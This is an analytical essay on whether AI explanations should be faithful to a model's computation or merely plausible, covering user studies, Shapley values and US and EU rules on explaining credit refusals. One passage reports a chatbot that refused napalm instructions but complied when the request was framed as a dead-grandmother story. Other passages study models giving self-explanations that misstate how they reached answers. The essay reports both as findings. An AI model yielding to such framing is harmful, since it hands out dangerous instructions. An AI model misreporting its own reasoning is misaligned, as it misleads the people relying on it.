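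The book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved performance on them by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes without help. So explanations may be safer for readers who already know enough to disagree with them.

### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues hoped that two-sided explanations would lead people to disagree with the AI when it was wrong. They compare the method to peer review, where an editor weighs arguments for and against a paper. Participants who saw both sides accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as those who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. This was better than the effect of one-sided explanations, which made people more likely to agree in general. However, the fall in acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is only about the size of its standard error.

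In one example, R1 correctly evaluated an integral. V3's argument against the answer was mostly a list of possible slips, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step. It did not show that R1 had made any of them. Such a list might make a reader more careful, but it could also make them doubt a correct answer.

The benefit of two-sided explanations also depended on whether participants thought they could solve the problem. Among those who said they might solve it with more time, 64.0% of judgements were correct with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 61.5% and 80.0%, so two-sided explanations may have made them less accurate. People who said they could not solve the problem did slightly better with R1's trace (58.9%) than with two-sided explanations (56.7%). These subgroups are smaller than the full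 samples, so the differences are even less certain.

Other experiments give mixed support. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, 16 per condition, to check claims designed to be hard to verify. People given one-sided explanations from ChatGPT were right 87% of the time when the explanation reached the correct verdict, but only 35% when it did not. People without help scored 61% and 49% on the same two groups of claims. Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but people who saw them were no more accurate than those who read Wikipedia passages.

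A model that has to argue for a falsehood may argue badly, and the reader then has to notice the flaw. For example, a model arguing against the correct claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted it.

Bansal and colleagues had tried a simpler version that highlighted evidence for the AI's two most likely answers. In their pilot study, this helped more than one-sided highlighting when the AI was wrong, but not when it was right. In the main study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Showing both sides only when the AI had low confidence brought no significant gain either.

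Mentioning an alternative does not by itself reduce over-reliance on the AI. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with another option, such as the one the person was likely to choose. People over-relied on the AI about as much as they did with one-sided explanations. Explaining why a person's own choice is worse still supports the AI's choice, and may be more persuasive because it addresses the person's objection.

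### Understanding the answer or the model?

Two-sided explanations may help someone judge an answer, but V3's arguments do not describe how R1 reached it. Participants seem not to have recognised this difference. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked those who had seen an explanation whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The share of responses that said yes was:

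| Explanation | Helped participants understand how the model reached its answer |
|---|---|
| One-sided explanation, by V3 | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation, by V3 | 72.4% |
| Summary of R1's trace | 64.0% |
| R1's reasoning trace | 56.5% |

The most popular explanation came from V3, which had not produced the answer or received R1's trace. For half of the problems, the answer it was explaining was wrong. R1's trace may not be faithful either, but unlike V3's explanation, it could have influenced the answer. This is clear evidence that people can feel they understand a model because of text that has no causal connection to what the model did.

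The integral problem suggests why people preferred V3's explanations. R1's trace arrives at a useful rule, raises doubts about whether it is valid, derives it again, and ends with how to format the answer. V3's explanation uses the same rule in a tidy derivation, which may well resemble part of what R1 did here because both models used a standard method. But on problems where R1's answer was wrong, no valid derivation of it existed, and V3 had to produce a convincing argument anyway.

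Length probably explains some of the difference, since V3 had a limit of 250 words and the traces had none. But the summaries of R1's traces were also under 250 words, and they scored 19 points lower than V3's one-sided explanations. The question may also have confused people. Someone who had just learned a way to solve the problem might say they understood "how the model reached its answer" when they meant only that they saw how anyone could reach it. A student can reasonably treat these as the same thing when a teacher works through a problem, but learning a solution from V3's explanation is different from understanding how the model reached its answer.

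Participants also accepted answers more often when they felt they understood. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found R1's trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). Traces that seemed helpful may have persuaded them. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so accepting an answer may also have led them to rate its trace more generously.

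Even when people are only checking the steps of a solution, their preferences don't reliably show which format helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats and planted an error in some of them. With the most popular format, which set out a plan and then followed it, people identified the faulty step 57.1% of the time and reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they identified 95.5% of the faulty steps and reported errors in only 7.7% of the correct solutions. However, the most popular format led by only 13 votes to 11, and participants rated the plain steps easiest to understand. The study is therefore stronger evidence that formats differ in usefulness than that people prefer the less useful ones.

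### Can people predict what the model will do next?

Simulatability is a stricter check on understanding than people's own ratings. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer.

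For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions. People then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The researchers discarded questions with no implied answer and calculated precision from the rest:

precision = questions where the model gave the implied answer / questions with an implied answer

For instance, if an explanation implied answers to six questions and the model gave five of those answers, precision would be 5/6, or 83%. Average precision on yes/no questions was about 80%. It made little difference whether the model wrote its explanation before or after answering.

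People also rated how plausible the explanations were, based on whether they were factually correct and logically coherent. For each question, Chen and colleagues compared four explanations, with each of the two models giving one before its answer and one after. The correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.012, or 0.021 using rankings, so in this experiment a more convincing explanation was almost no better as a guide to the model's other answers. Disagreement between raters does not explain the result, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more useful for prediction.

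The precision measure seems able to detect bad explanations. When the researchers made a model defend an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But the 80% average doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because people might have predicted many of the answers without them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) addresses this with the same comparison used in the normalized simulatability gain.

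## Does the intended use settle which standard applies?

Someone who watches a robot for fun may enjoy a made-up reason for its moves, but the same reason would waste the time of an engineer who has to repair it. Agarwal and colleagues build an argument on differences like this one. It has three premises:

1. An explanation is valuable if it serves its reader's goal.
2. Some readers, such as doctors, can reach their goal only with a faithful explanation.
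3. Other readers, such as students, need a plausible explanation, and a faithful one may be no use to them.

They conclude that the intended use decides which standard an explanation should meet.

To support the second premise, they imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from medical records. Its explanation cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level. These sound relevant to the doctor, who accepts the prediction without checking further. But the prediction actually depends on something like the number of days since the patient's last visit or the weekday of the appointment.

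The third premise rests on the example of a student who asks a model for the value of 5! (five factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5). The model may have memorised the answer. A faithful explanation would then be that it recalled the answer, which would teach the student nothing about factorials. Agarwal and colleagues say that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 is the better explanation. They also place fields on a scale from healthcare, finance and law, which require faithfulness, to education and storytelling, which favour plausibility.

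### What did the student ask?

The multiplication answers the student's question about why 5! is 120, and it is correct whatever happened inside the model. It would be unfaithful only if it came with the claim that the model had multiplied the numbers this way. A report of memorisation explains how the model produced "120", which is a different question. The standards do not conflict in this example because each question has its own correct answer.

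The student needs an explanation that is true of factorials and easy to follow, and a plausible explanation may not be true. Suppose the student next asks for 0! and gets the answer 0, with the explanation that multiplying no numbers together leaves nothing. Many beginners would find this convincing, but 0! is 1.

A student might also have reason to ask about the model. If it has memorised 5!, getting that answer right is little evidence that it can work out 23!, and a student who plans to use it for the rest of their homework would want to know that. In some lessons, the subject can hardly be separated from the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) cites research that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and used them to teach grandmasters. No textbook contained these concepts, so the lesson had to come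 from what the program computes, and a plausible but invented strategy would have been a poor substitute.

The doctor's case also contains two questions: whether the patient is at risk, and why the model predicted it. The doctor cares about the first, but has treated the prediction as evidence, and its weight depends on what produced it. If the model had only pointed to a test result that the doctor could look up and interpret, its inner workings would have mattered much less. The doctor differs from the student mainly in relying on the model's output as evidence. Their fields matter less, although high stakes make a mistake more serious.

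### The model or the world

A technical dispute shows how a use can decide between two explanations without any choice between accuracy and plausibility. It concerns Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. The method reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the expected output changes when it reveals feature i:

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ i) − v(S)]

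Here M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of features revealed before i, and v is the expected output given the revealed features. The dispute is about how to treat the features still hidden. The interventional version varies them independently of the revealed features, while the observational version accounts for how the two are statistically related.

Suppose a loan model's risk score is 10 times the applicant's debt, measured in standard deviations above the average, and the model ignores how many credit cards the applicant has. Debt and number of cards follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both has a score of 10. The interventional version credits all 10 points to debt. In the observational version, revealing the number of cards first raises the expected score from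 0 to 8, because people with many cards tend to owe more, while revealing it after debt changes nothing. The cards get the average of these two changes, 4 points, and debt gets the other 6.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the application should decide which standard applies. If a credit model ignores how many cards applicants have, those who cancel their cards will find their score unchanged, so they need the interventional version. The researchers tested this on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by each method, then set up to ten of them to the average, in order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed for the kind of model they used, because a feature's interventional value is how far the model's log odds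 move when that feature is set to its average.

A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares less about any particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The observational ranking found more of the 40 because it also credited genes that the model did not use because it used correlated genes instead. The applicant is asking about the model and the biologist is asking about the world, so they need different explanations, but both need an accurate answer.

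### Where a conflict remains

Some readers need facts about the model but can't use an accurate description of it. Orgad and colleagues point out that a radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels activate. Even a developer may get little from learning that two layers of a network interact. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) recall their own experiment, in which people who saw the internals of a simple linear regression became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

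Here, making an explanation more complete can make it harder to understand. The usual solution is to leave out some details, which is different from giving a false reason. In the epilepsy example, "mostly the appointment dates" could be enough of an explanation for the doctor.

The conflict between matching expectations and being accurate is sharper when an explanation isn't meant to inform. A false account of how a storytelling app generated its dragon may entertain a child better than a true one, and it does little harm if nobody relies on it. A false account may also work better for a company that wants a customer to accept a decision, but it harms the customer.

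Liao and Vaughan propose that a good explanation should at least be relatively faithful to how the model works, understandable to the person who receives it, and useful for that person's goals. They say "relatively" because any post-hoc explanation loses some information. They want researchers to find out how faithful explanations need to be for different uses, and expect debugging to require more faithfulness than casual use. Agarwal and colleagues quote the same three criteria but say the value of these criteria depends on the application. Liao and Vaughan call the criteria a minimum, so on their view the intended use can lower how much faithfulness is required, but some is always required. They don't say how much is enough.

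Sometimes people do not need to know why a model gave a particular output. In a study of code-generating tools that Liao and Vaughan describe, people mainly wanted explanations that would help them write better prompts. General information about what the model could do and advice on changing a prompt seemed more useful to them than an explanation of one output.

### Several things called "explanation"

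Explanatory pluralism is the view that people use the word "explanation" for several different things, and that none of them can replace the others. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four according to what the questioner wants to change:

| | A particular case | The general pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's mechanism** | Diagnostic: what in the model produced this output | Expectation: how the model tends to behave |
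| **People and their setting** | Explication: what helps this person understand the output | Role: why this model is suitable for this job |

Another of Agarwal and colleagues' examples shows the risk of treating an explanation of one case as a general pattern. A chatbot refused to describe how to make napalm, and its explanation listed "napalm" as an important word. It then complied when the request came inside a story about a dead grandmother, so anyone who had read the explanation as a rule about what the chatbot refuses would have been wrong. Agarwal and colleagues also infer that the refusal was not really based on the chemical, but this goes too far, because the word might have contributed to the refusal and then been outweighed by the story in the second request.

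Yao requires an explication to rest on an accurate diagnosis of the mechanism, so pluralism does not allow every story that helps a person understand. Yao still accepts simplification, and compares it to teaching Newtonian physics before relativity. Newton's laws are not strictly true, but they work well at low speeds and large sizes, whereas a convincing but false reason for a model's output has no such range in which it works.

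Yao's requirement suits the doctor but seems too strict for the student. The multiplication makes "120" understandable even if the model never multiplied anything.

### Explanations to act on

In 2026, Orgad and colleagues focused on what people can do with an explanation, rather than whether it matches their expectations or the model's computation. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings guide decisions outside interpretability research, and they judge it by how precisely it specifies an action and how good the evidence is that the action works. In one of their examples, robot-learning researchers traced which training demonstrations hurt performance and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. Such successes are still a small part of the field. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer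 who found the work insufficiently actionable.

A false reason can change somebody's decision, so a changed decision isn't enough to count as success. Success depends mostly on the evidence required. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to show that people decide better with an explanation, and that a method for changing a model beats simpler ones such as rewording the prompt. They keep faithfulness as a separate test.

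They demand less of explanations for lay readers, and mention plausibility ratings as a common measure of how understandable those explanations are. These ratings are a poor guide to whether a reader will act well, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave similar ratings to justifications for right and wrong answers.

Herrewijnen and colleagues consider self-explanations highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very actionable. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". But they recommend that people treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. This advice looks unsafe by their own standard, because self-explanations may be unfaithful.

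The two claims are compatible only if they apply to different uses. Suppose a model writes that a patient's seizures began after a head injury, and that this supports a diagnosis of epilepsy. A doctor can check the notes for the injury and judge the inference from medical knowledge. If the notes confirm the injury and the inference is sound, the doctor can safely act on the argument, even if something else led the model to the diagnosis. The warning is therefore too broad, because it applies only when the explanation is the reader's reason for trusting the model's verdict.

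Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest going further and having the model present evidence for and against several diagnoses, while the doctor makes the decision. Because the model gives no verdict, the explanation can't misreport one. But the model still selects the evidence, and a doctor may not notice what is missing. The reader must also be able to check the arguments, and Palod and colleagues' study provided only weak evidence that arguments on both sides helped non-experts reject wrong answers.

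Herrewijnen and colleagues also propose that when a model makes decisions itself, its self-explanations could help developers, regulators and affected people to audit, debug and contest those decisions. Treating explanations as arguments does not work for this use, because a good argument for refusing a loan doesn't tell an auditor whether the model refused it for that reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that self-explanations are not enough on their own for fully autonomous systems in high-stakes settings. They also suggest using language models to put technical explanations into plain words, with a verification step to catch distortions. Their paper is an opinion piece, and they have not tested these proposals.

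### One refusal, four readers

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying who can interpret it. They list the roles people may have around a system, with a loan model as one example. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, develops the same example and treats opacity as relative to the person, so a system is opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge their role requires. A bank teller may only need to know what format to enter a date of birth in, which would be little help to someone repairing the model.

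Suppose a loan model adds 30 points of risk for an applicant's debts and 25 for submitting the form at three in the morning. It recommends refusal at 50 points or more, so this applicant, with 55, doesn't get the loan. Using an input like the hour is plausible. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes a sizeable body of research on using more than financial data for credit scoring.

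**The applicant** wants to get the loan next time or contest the refusal. "Pay off some of your debts" is useful only if doing so would bring the score below 50 with everything else unchanged. The applicant also needs to know that the model used the hour of the application, because applying at noon would be much easier than paying off debts, and using the hour may be grounds for a complaint.

**The developer** wants to correct the model without breaking something else. They need to know which internal variables carry the effect of the hour, and what happens to other applicants' scores if those variables change. They may also need to know why the model learned to penalise late applications. The explanation can be highly technical, and it doesn't matter if it sounds strange.

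An auditor wants to know whether the model treats people unfairly in general. Zednik's example is a model that has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. An accurate explanation of one refusal can't settle this, because the auditor needs to know about the whole population of applicants, in which the hour might, for instance, stand in for night-shift work. Observational Shapley values can help because they may give credit to a sensitive feature that the model never receives but can infer from other features. An auditor may therefore want explanations of both the model and the data.

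**The loan officer** has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit, describes a method that shows the officer earlier customers with similar profiles, whose repayment records agree with the model's prediction. These records must be correct, and the similarities must be relevant to repayment. Even then, the officer could be misled, because a few similar customers who defaulted are weak evidence if many others repaid. If the officer also counts the model's score as evidence, they need to know that 25 of its points come from the hour.

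| Reader | Decision | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What to change or contest | The stated change would reverse this decision, and no important factor is missing |
| Developer | What to repair | Intervening on the identified part has the predicted effect, and few others |
| Auditor | Whether to approve or sanction the system | The stated pattern holds across applicants, including through indirect routes |
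| Loan officer | Whether to follow the recommendation | The comparisons are representative, and the score rests on signs of repayment |

The four readers need different facts in different amounts of detail, so in this case the intended use determines which facts an explanation has to get right. An explanation is more useful to them if they can understand it, but a false account of the model would help none of them, however convincing it was.

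### When the explanation travels

An explanation is harder to fit to its use when it has more than one reader. An applicant may show a refusal letter to a lawyer, and a loan officer may forward a complaint to the developers. Orgad and colleagues encourage such exchanges because a clinician's complaint about unreliable explanations may alert engineers to a fault. One person can also have several roles. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient makes the final decision about treatment.

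A lender could answer this objection by giving each reader a different amount of detail, as long as every version is true. Tomsett and colleagues mention the fear that applicants who understand a model well could game it, which might justify withholding some details from applicants but not giving them a false explanation.

Even a true explanation can mislead if a reader applies it to cases it doesn't cover. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) examines this problem with a fictional applicant, Alex, whose predicted credit score of 31 leads to a refusal. Participants must say whether the explanation gives them enough information to answer further questions, such as whether the rate of on-time payments is the most important factor for all applicants. An explanation of Alex's score might be enough for Alex but not for an auditor who needs to answer that question.

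Uses also change after a system's release. Liao and Vaughan note that people may use the same AI search engine to plan a trip, research a report or write a poem, and that nobody can anticipate every use of a language model. An explanation that was harmless in a game could become harmful when somebody relies on it at work. Liao and Vaughan recommend letting people question a model with their own inputs, but warn that transparency can burden users who lack technical training. Labelling each explanation as describing either the model or the subject matter would help, because that stays the same when the use changes.

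Readers may overlook such a statement, however, and mistake a justification for a report of what the model did. When Liao and Vaughan asked ChatGPT for reasons, it often produced justifications that had little to do with its internal process, such as the purpose a recommendation served. Liao and Vaughan think justifications can be useful if they are presented truthfully. But many participants in Palod and colleagues' study felt they understood how a model had reached its answer after reading a justification produced by a different model.

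Liao and Vaughan reproduce a conversation with an early version of GPT-4 that shows why the difference matters. When asked why it had translated "doctor" into Portuguese with a masculine noun, the model replied that the masculine was usually the default. It then listed "teacher" among the professions whose default was feminine. In a new session, it translated "teacher" with a masculine noun and again cited the masculine default. A reader who took the earlier answers as a report of how the model translates would have wrongly predicted a feminine noun.

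### Who chooses the use?

The most serious difficulty arises when the person who decides what an explanation is for also benefits from what it leaves out. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want it to work, so the company has reason to provide helpful explanations. But a bank and an applicant it has refused have opposing interests. The applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has an incentive to offer one that is hard to contest.

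Such a bank could say that its explanations are meant to help customers understand, and then score them by customer satisfaction. Agarwal and colleagues place finance among the fields that demand faithfulness, which would count against this, but faithfulness alone wouldn't solve the problem. In the points example, the applicant would have received the loan either with smaller debts or by applying at noon. The bank can truthfully give either explanation, and it has every reason to choose the first.

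Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods leave much room for such choices. Different methods and settings can give different explanations of the same decision, and an outsider usually can't detect that the bank has picked a convenient one. Checking an explanation against the model only partly helps. At best, an examiner can test whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to do more would often learn more by testing the model's decisions directly.

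One reply is that somebody other than the bank, such as the applicant or a regulator, should specify the use. The explanation would still depend on the intended use, but we would have to say who intends it. Bordt and colleagues add that if society won't allow the operator of an opaque model any discretion, it has to forbid such models in favour of inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. The points system above is simple enough to be inherently interpretable. If the bank had to publish it, the applicant would see the 25 points for the hour even if the bank chose to mention a different reason.

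## What does the law ask an explanation to match?

Laws in the United States and the European Union largely determine the purpose of a bank's refusal letters. Three of their rules can apply when a lender rejects an applicant with the help of a model, and they differ in how accurate, readable and detailed the explanation must be.

### The age of the car

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a US law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, gives applicants a right to the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* states that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

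Regulation B requires a lender to give the faithful reason for a refusal, even when a different reason would be more plausible. Its commentary gives the example of the age of an applicant's car. If this was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Likewise, if the model that counted the hour of an application refused someone because of the hour, the lender has to say so and can't substitute "your debts are too high."

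The law doesn't require much detail, however. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". By the same logic, it could list "time of application" and leave the applicant to guess whether to apply earlier or later. The CFPB also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

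The same rule applies to human decisions. If a loan officer decides without a scoring system, the reasons given must relate to what the officer actually reviewed. If an application passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. A lender that refuses someone because a credit report shows missed payments must name the missed payments, not just mention the report.

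Many lenders use a form with a checklist of common reasons. Appendix C to the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B, reprinted by CustomsMobile, says that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the list if it used a different factor.

### Which reasons are the principal ones?

A scoring system may use dozens of factors, so a lender needs a way to choose which to report. The CFPB accepts several methods. The lender can report the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. It can also use the average for all applicants, or another method that gives substantially similar results.

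These methods can disagree. Take the earlier applicant with 30 points of risk for debts and 25 for the hour, and suppose the averages for other people were these:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| Hour of application | 25 | 8 | 6 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant has 2 extra points for debts and 17 for the hour, so the hour ranks first. Compared with everyone, the applicant has 20 extra points for debts and 19 for the hour, so debts rank first. The first comparison explains why the lender refused this person rather than narrowly accepting them, and the second explains why the model rated them as riskier than a typical applicant.

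The lender could report both factors here, and it must not leave out a principal reason. But if the model used twenty factors and the notice had room for four, the choice of explanation method could determine whether the hour appears on the notice. So some of the discretion that worried Bordt and colleagues remains, even though every reason listed must be true.

### Withdrawn guidance, same rule

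The CFPB had also issued guidance about AI. Circular 2022-03, which the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises, covered lenders that use complex algorithms, including machine learning. Circular 2023-03 covered the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

Lenders' duty to give accurate reasons doesn't depend on the withdrawn circulars. The National Consumer Law Center notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once, mostly because its policy had turned against issuing guidance, and did not dispute their content. Regulation B and its commentary are not on the list, and their passages about accurate reasons were still in place in August 2026, with no exception for complicated models. Lenders have lost a statement that spelled this out for AI, so they may overlook the rule more easily.

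### Ten euros a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her as not creditworthy.

CK asked how the assessment worked. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But the score showed very good credit standing. If that was so, the explanation was readable and sensible but could not account for the refusal.

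An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not told CK enough, and a dispute followed over what more it had to tell her. A court-appointed expert thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether the company had described its method correctly.

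In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. If the actual profiling gave a different result from the one received by CK, the person profiled in the case, the company must explain the difference.

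The Court starts from the purpose of an explanation, which is to let people exercise their right to contest an automated decision. They can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. This is the argument from intended use, except that the law sets the use instead of the company. If the explanation gave CK a false reason or an algorithm she couldn't understand, she couldn't contest the decision effectively.

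The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation could be quite short, but the Court did not say that any true counterfactual would be enough. A letter that told the applicant with 55 points only about the debts would leave out some of the data behind the decision. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

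CK may be unable to check an explanation that is short enough for her to understand. The Austrian court had worried that a company could send incorrect information without anyone noticing. The Court of Justice did not give CK a right to everything on the expert's list. It ruled that a company which claims trade secrets, or the privacy of other customers, must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Officials could also compare this information with the explanation. But someone has to bring a case first, and CK's began over a contract worth €120 a year.

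### A newer right, with an awkward start date

The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. At many lenders, though, a loan officer looks at the model's recommendation and then decides. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can cover those decisions too. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*).

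The person must ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as a credit scoring system. Critical infrastructure systems are also listed, but the right does not cover them. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* sets the provision beside recital 171, an introductory note to the Act that refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so someone in CK's position would still rely on the GDPR.

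Unlike the other two rules, Article 86 has no equivalent of the word "actually", but it probably still requires accuracy, since a false account of the system's role would hardly explain that role. It is less clear what Article 86 means by the "main elements of the decision". These could be the factors that moved the score, or just the grounds that the loan officer would give for the refusal. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the Court's view of "meaningful information" should carry over to the AI Act, and that people should learn which data the system used and how these led to the outcome. The GDPR and Article 86 both use the word "meaningful", which supports this reading. But only the GDPR refers to the "logic involved", so a court could require less under Article 86. BEUC has asked for official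 guidelines on the point.

Formally, the right in Article 86 already applies, although a change to the Act's timetable makes the start date less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. But it postponed only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026.

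Few people may be able to use the right to an explanation under Article 86 yet. The postponed sections include Article 6, which determines whether a system counts as high-risk. The Omnibus also contains a rule for older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. A lender with a scoring model in use today could argue that it owes nobody an explanation until somebody significantly redesigns the model after December 2027. An applicant could reply that lawmakers chose which sections to postpone and did not include Article 86. The wording seems to favour the lender, because the rule for older systems covers the whole Act.

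### The three rules side by side

| | Regulation B (US) | GDPR after CK's case (EU) | AI Act, Article 86 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must the reason be the real cause?** | Yes, the factors actually considered or scored | Yes, the procedure and principles actually applied | Probably, but the text does not say so outright |
| **Must a layperson understand it?** | The reason must be specific, but its relevance may remain unclear | Yes, it must be concise and intelligible | Yes, it must be "clear and meaningful" |
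| **How deep must it go?** | Names of the principal factors, without how or why they counted | Which data the system used and how they led to the result, but not the full algorithm | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of the three requires an explanation to be plausible in the sense of convincing. The European rules require it to be understandable, but a person can understand that a lender marked them down for applying at night and still find that reason absurd. This reaction is useful because it may lead them to complain.

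Under these rules, a lender has to know which inputs affected the decision and, in Europe, roughly how. It doesn't have to trace features through the network's internal workings, as Lindsey and colleagues did for addition.

### When the real reason is a strange combination

Even this can be difficult if some of a model's inputs matter only in combination. Suppose a lender's model adds 40 points of risk for applicants who have moved home in the past year and also have a car more than ten years old, but adds nothing for either fact alone. An applicant with both gets another 15 points for debts, for a total of 55, and the model again refuses anyone who scores 50 or more.

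The methods in the US commentary compare scores factor by factor, but these 40 points come from the combination of an old car and a short residence. Shapley values are one way to divide them. The calculation starts from someone with no debts, a newer car and a settled address, and changes one factor at a time, in every possible order. Whichever half of the pair changes second accounts for all 40 points, so on average each half gets 20, and debts get 15. The lender could then list "length of residence", "age of automobile" and "amount of debts". The model scored all three factors, so this list probably satisfies Regulation B. However, a reader would naturally think that an old car counts against every applicant. The commentary doesn't discuss combinations, and nothing in it prevents a lender from naming the pair as a single reason, which would be clearer.

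The applicant would have passed without the debts, but an explanation that mentioned only the debts would not comply with the law because it would leave out the larger part of the score.

For the European rules the lender has to add how the factors worked. A letter could read:

> Our scoring system recommended refusal, and a loan officer followed its recommendation. The main reason was that you moved house in the past year and your car is more than ten years old. The system treats these two facts as a risk only when they occur together. Your debts also counted against you. The system would have recommended approval if you had moved earlier, had a newer car or had no debts.

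This explanation is short and a layperson can follow it, although the rule it describes is peculiar. It also covers the loan officer's part in the decision, which Article 86 would require. The lender doesn't have to defend the rule in the letter. If the lender can't defend it at all, the model has a problem that a more natural-sounding explanation would only hide.

A combination of three hundred inputs is much harder to describe. The lender can't send the formula, and it can't use the model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining the decision. A label such as "overall financial stability" doesn't describe anything the model used if the model scored no such factor. It is safer to rerun the model on altered versions of the application and report the changes that reverse the result. Sometimes no single change is enough, and the letter would then have to describe two or three changes together.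 These tests show what would have altered the decision, but the lender still has to check that the letter covers the principal factors.

If the recommendation came from a language model, the lender can't just ask the model for its reasons and copy them into the notice, because models often leave out influences that changed their answers. The lender would have to test those reasons on altered applications too. Regulation B and the GDPR don't exempt a lender when no short description passes the tests, so its remaining option is to make the decision in a way it can explain.

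## Can an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals be causally true?

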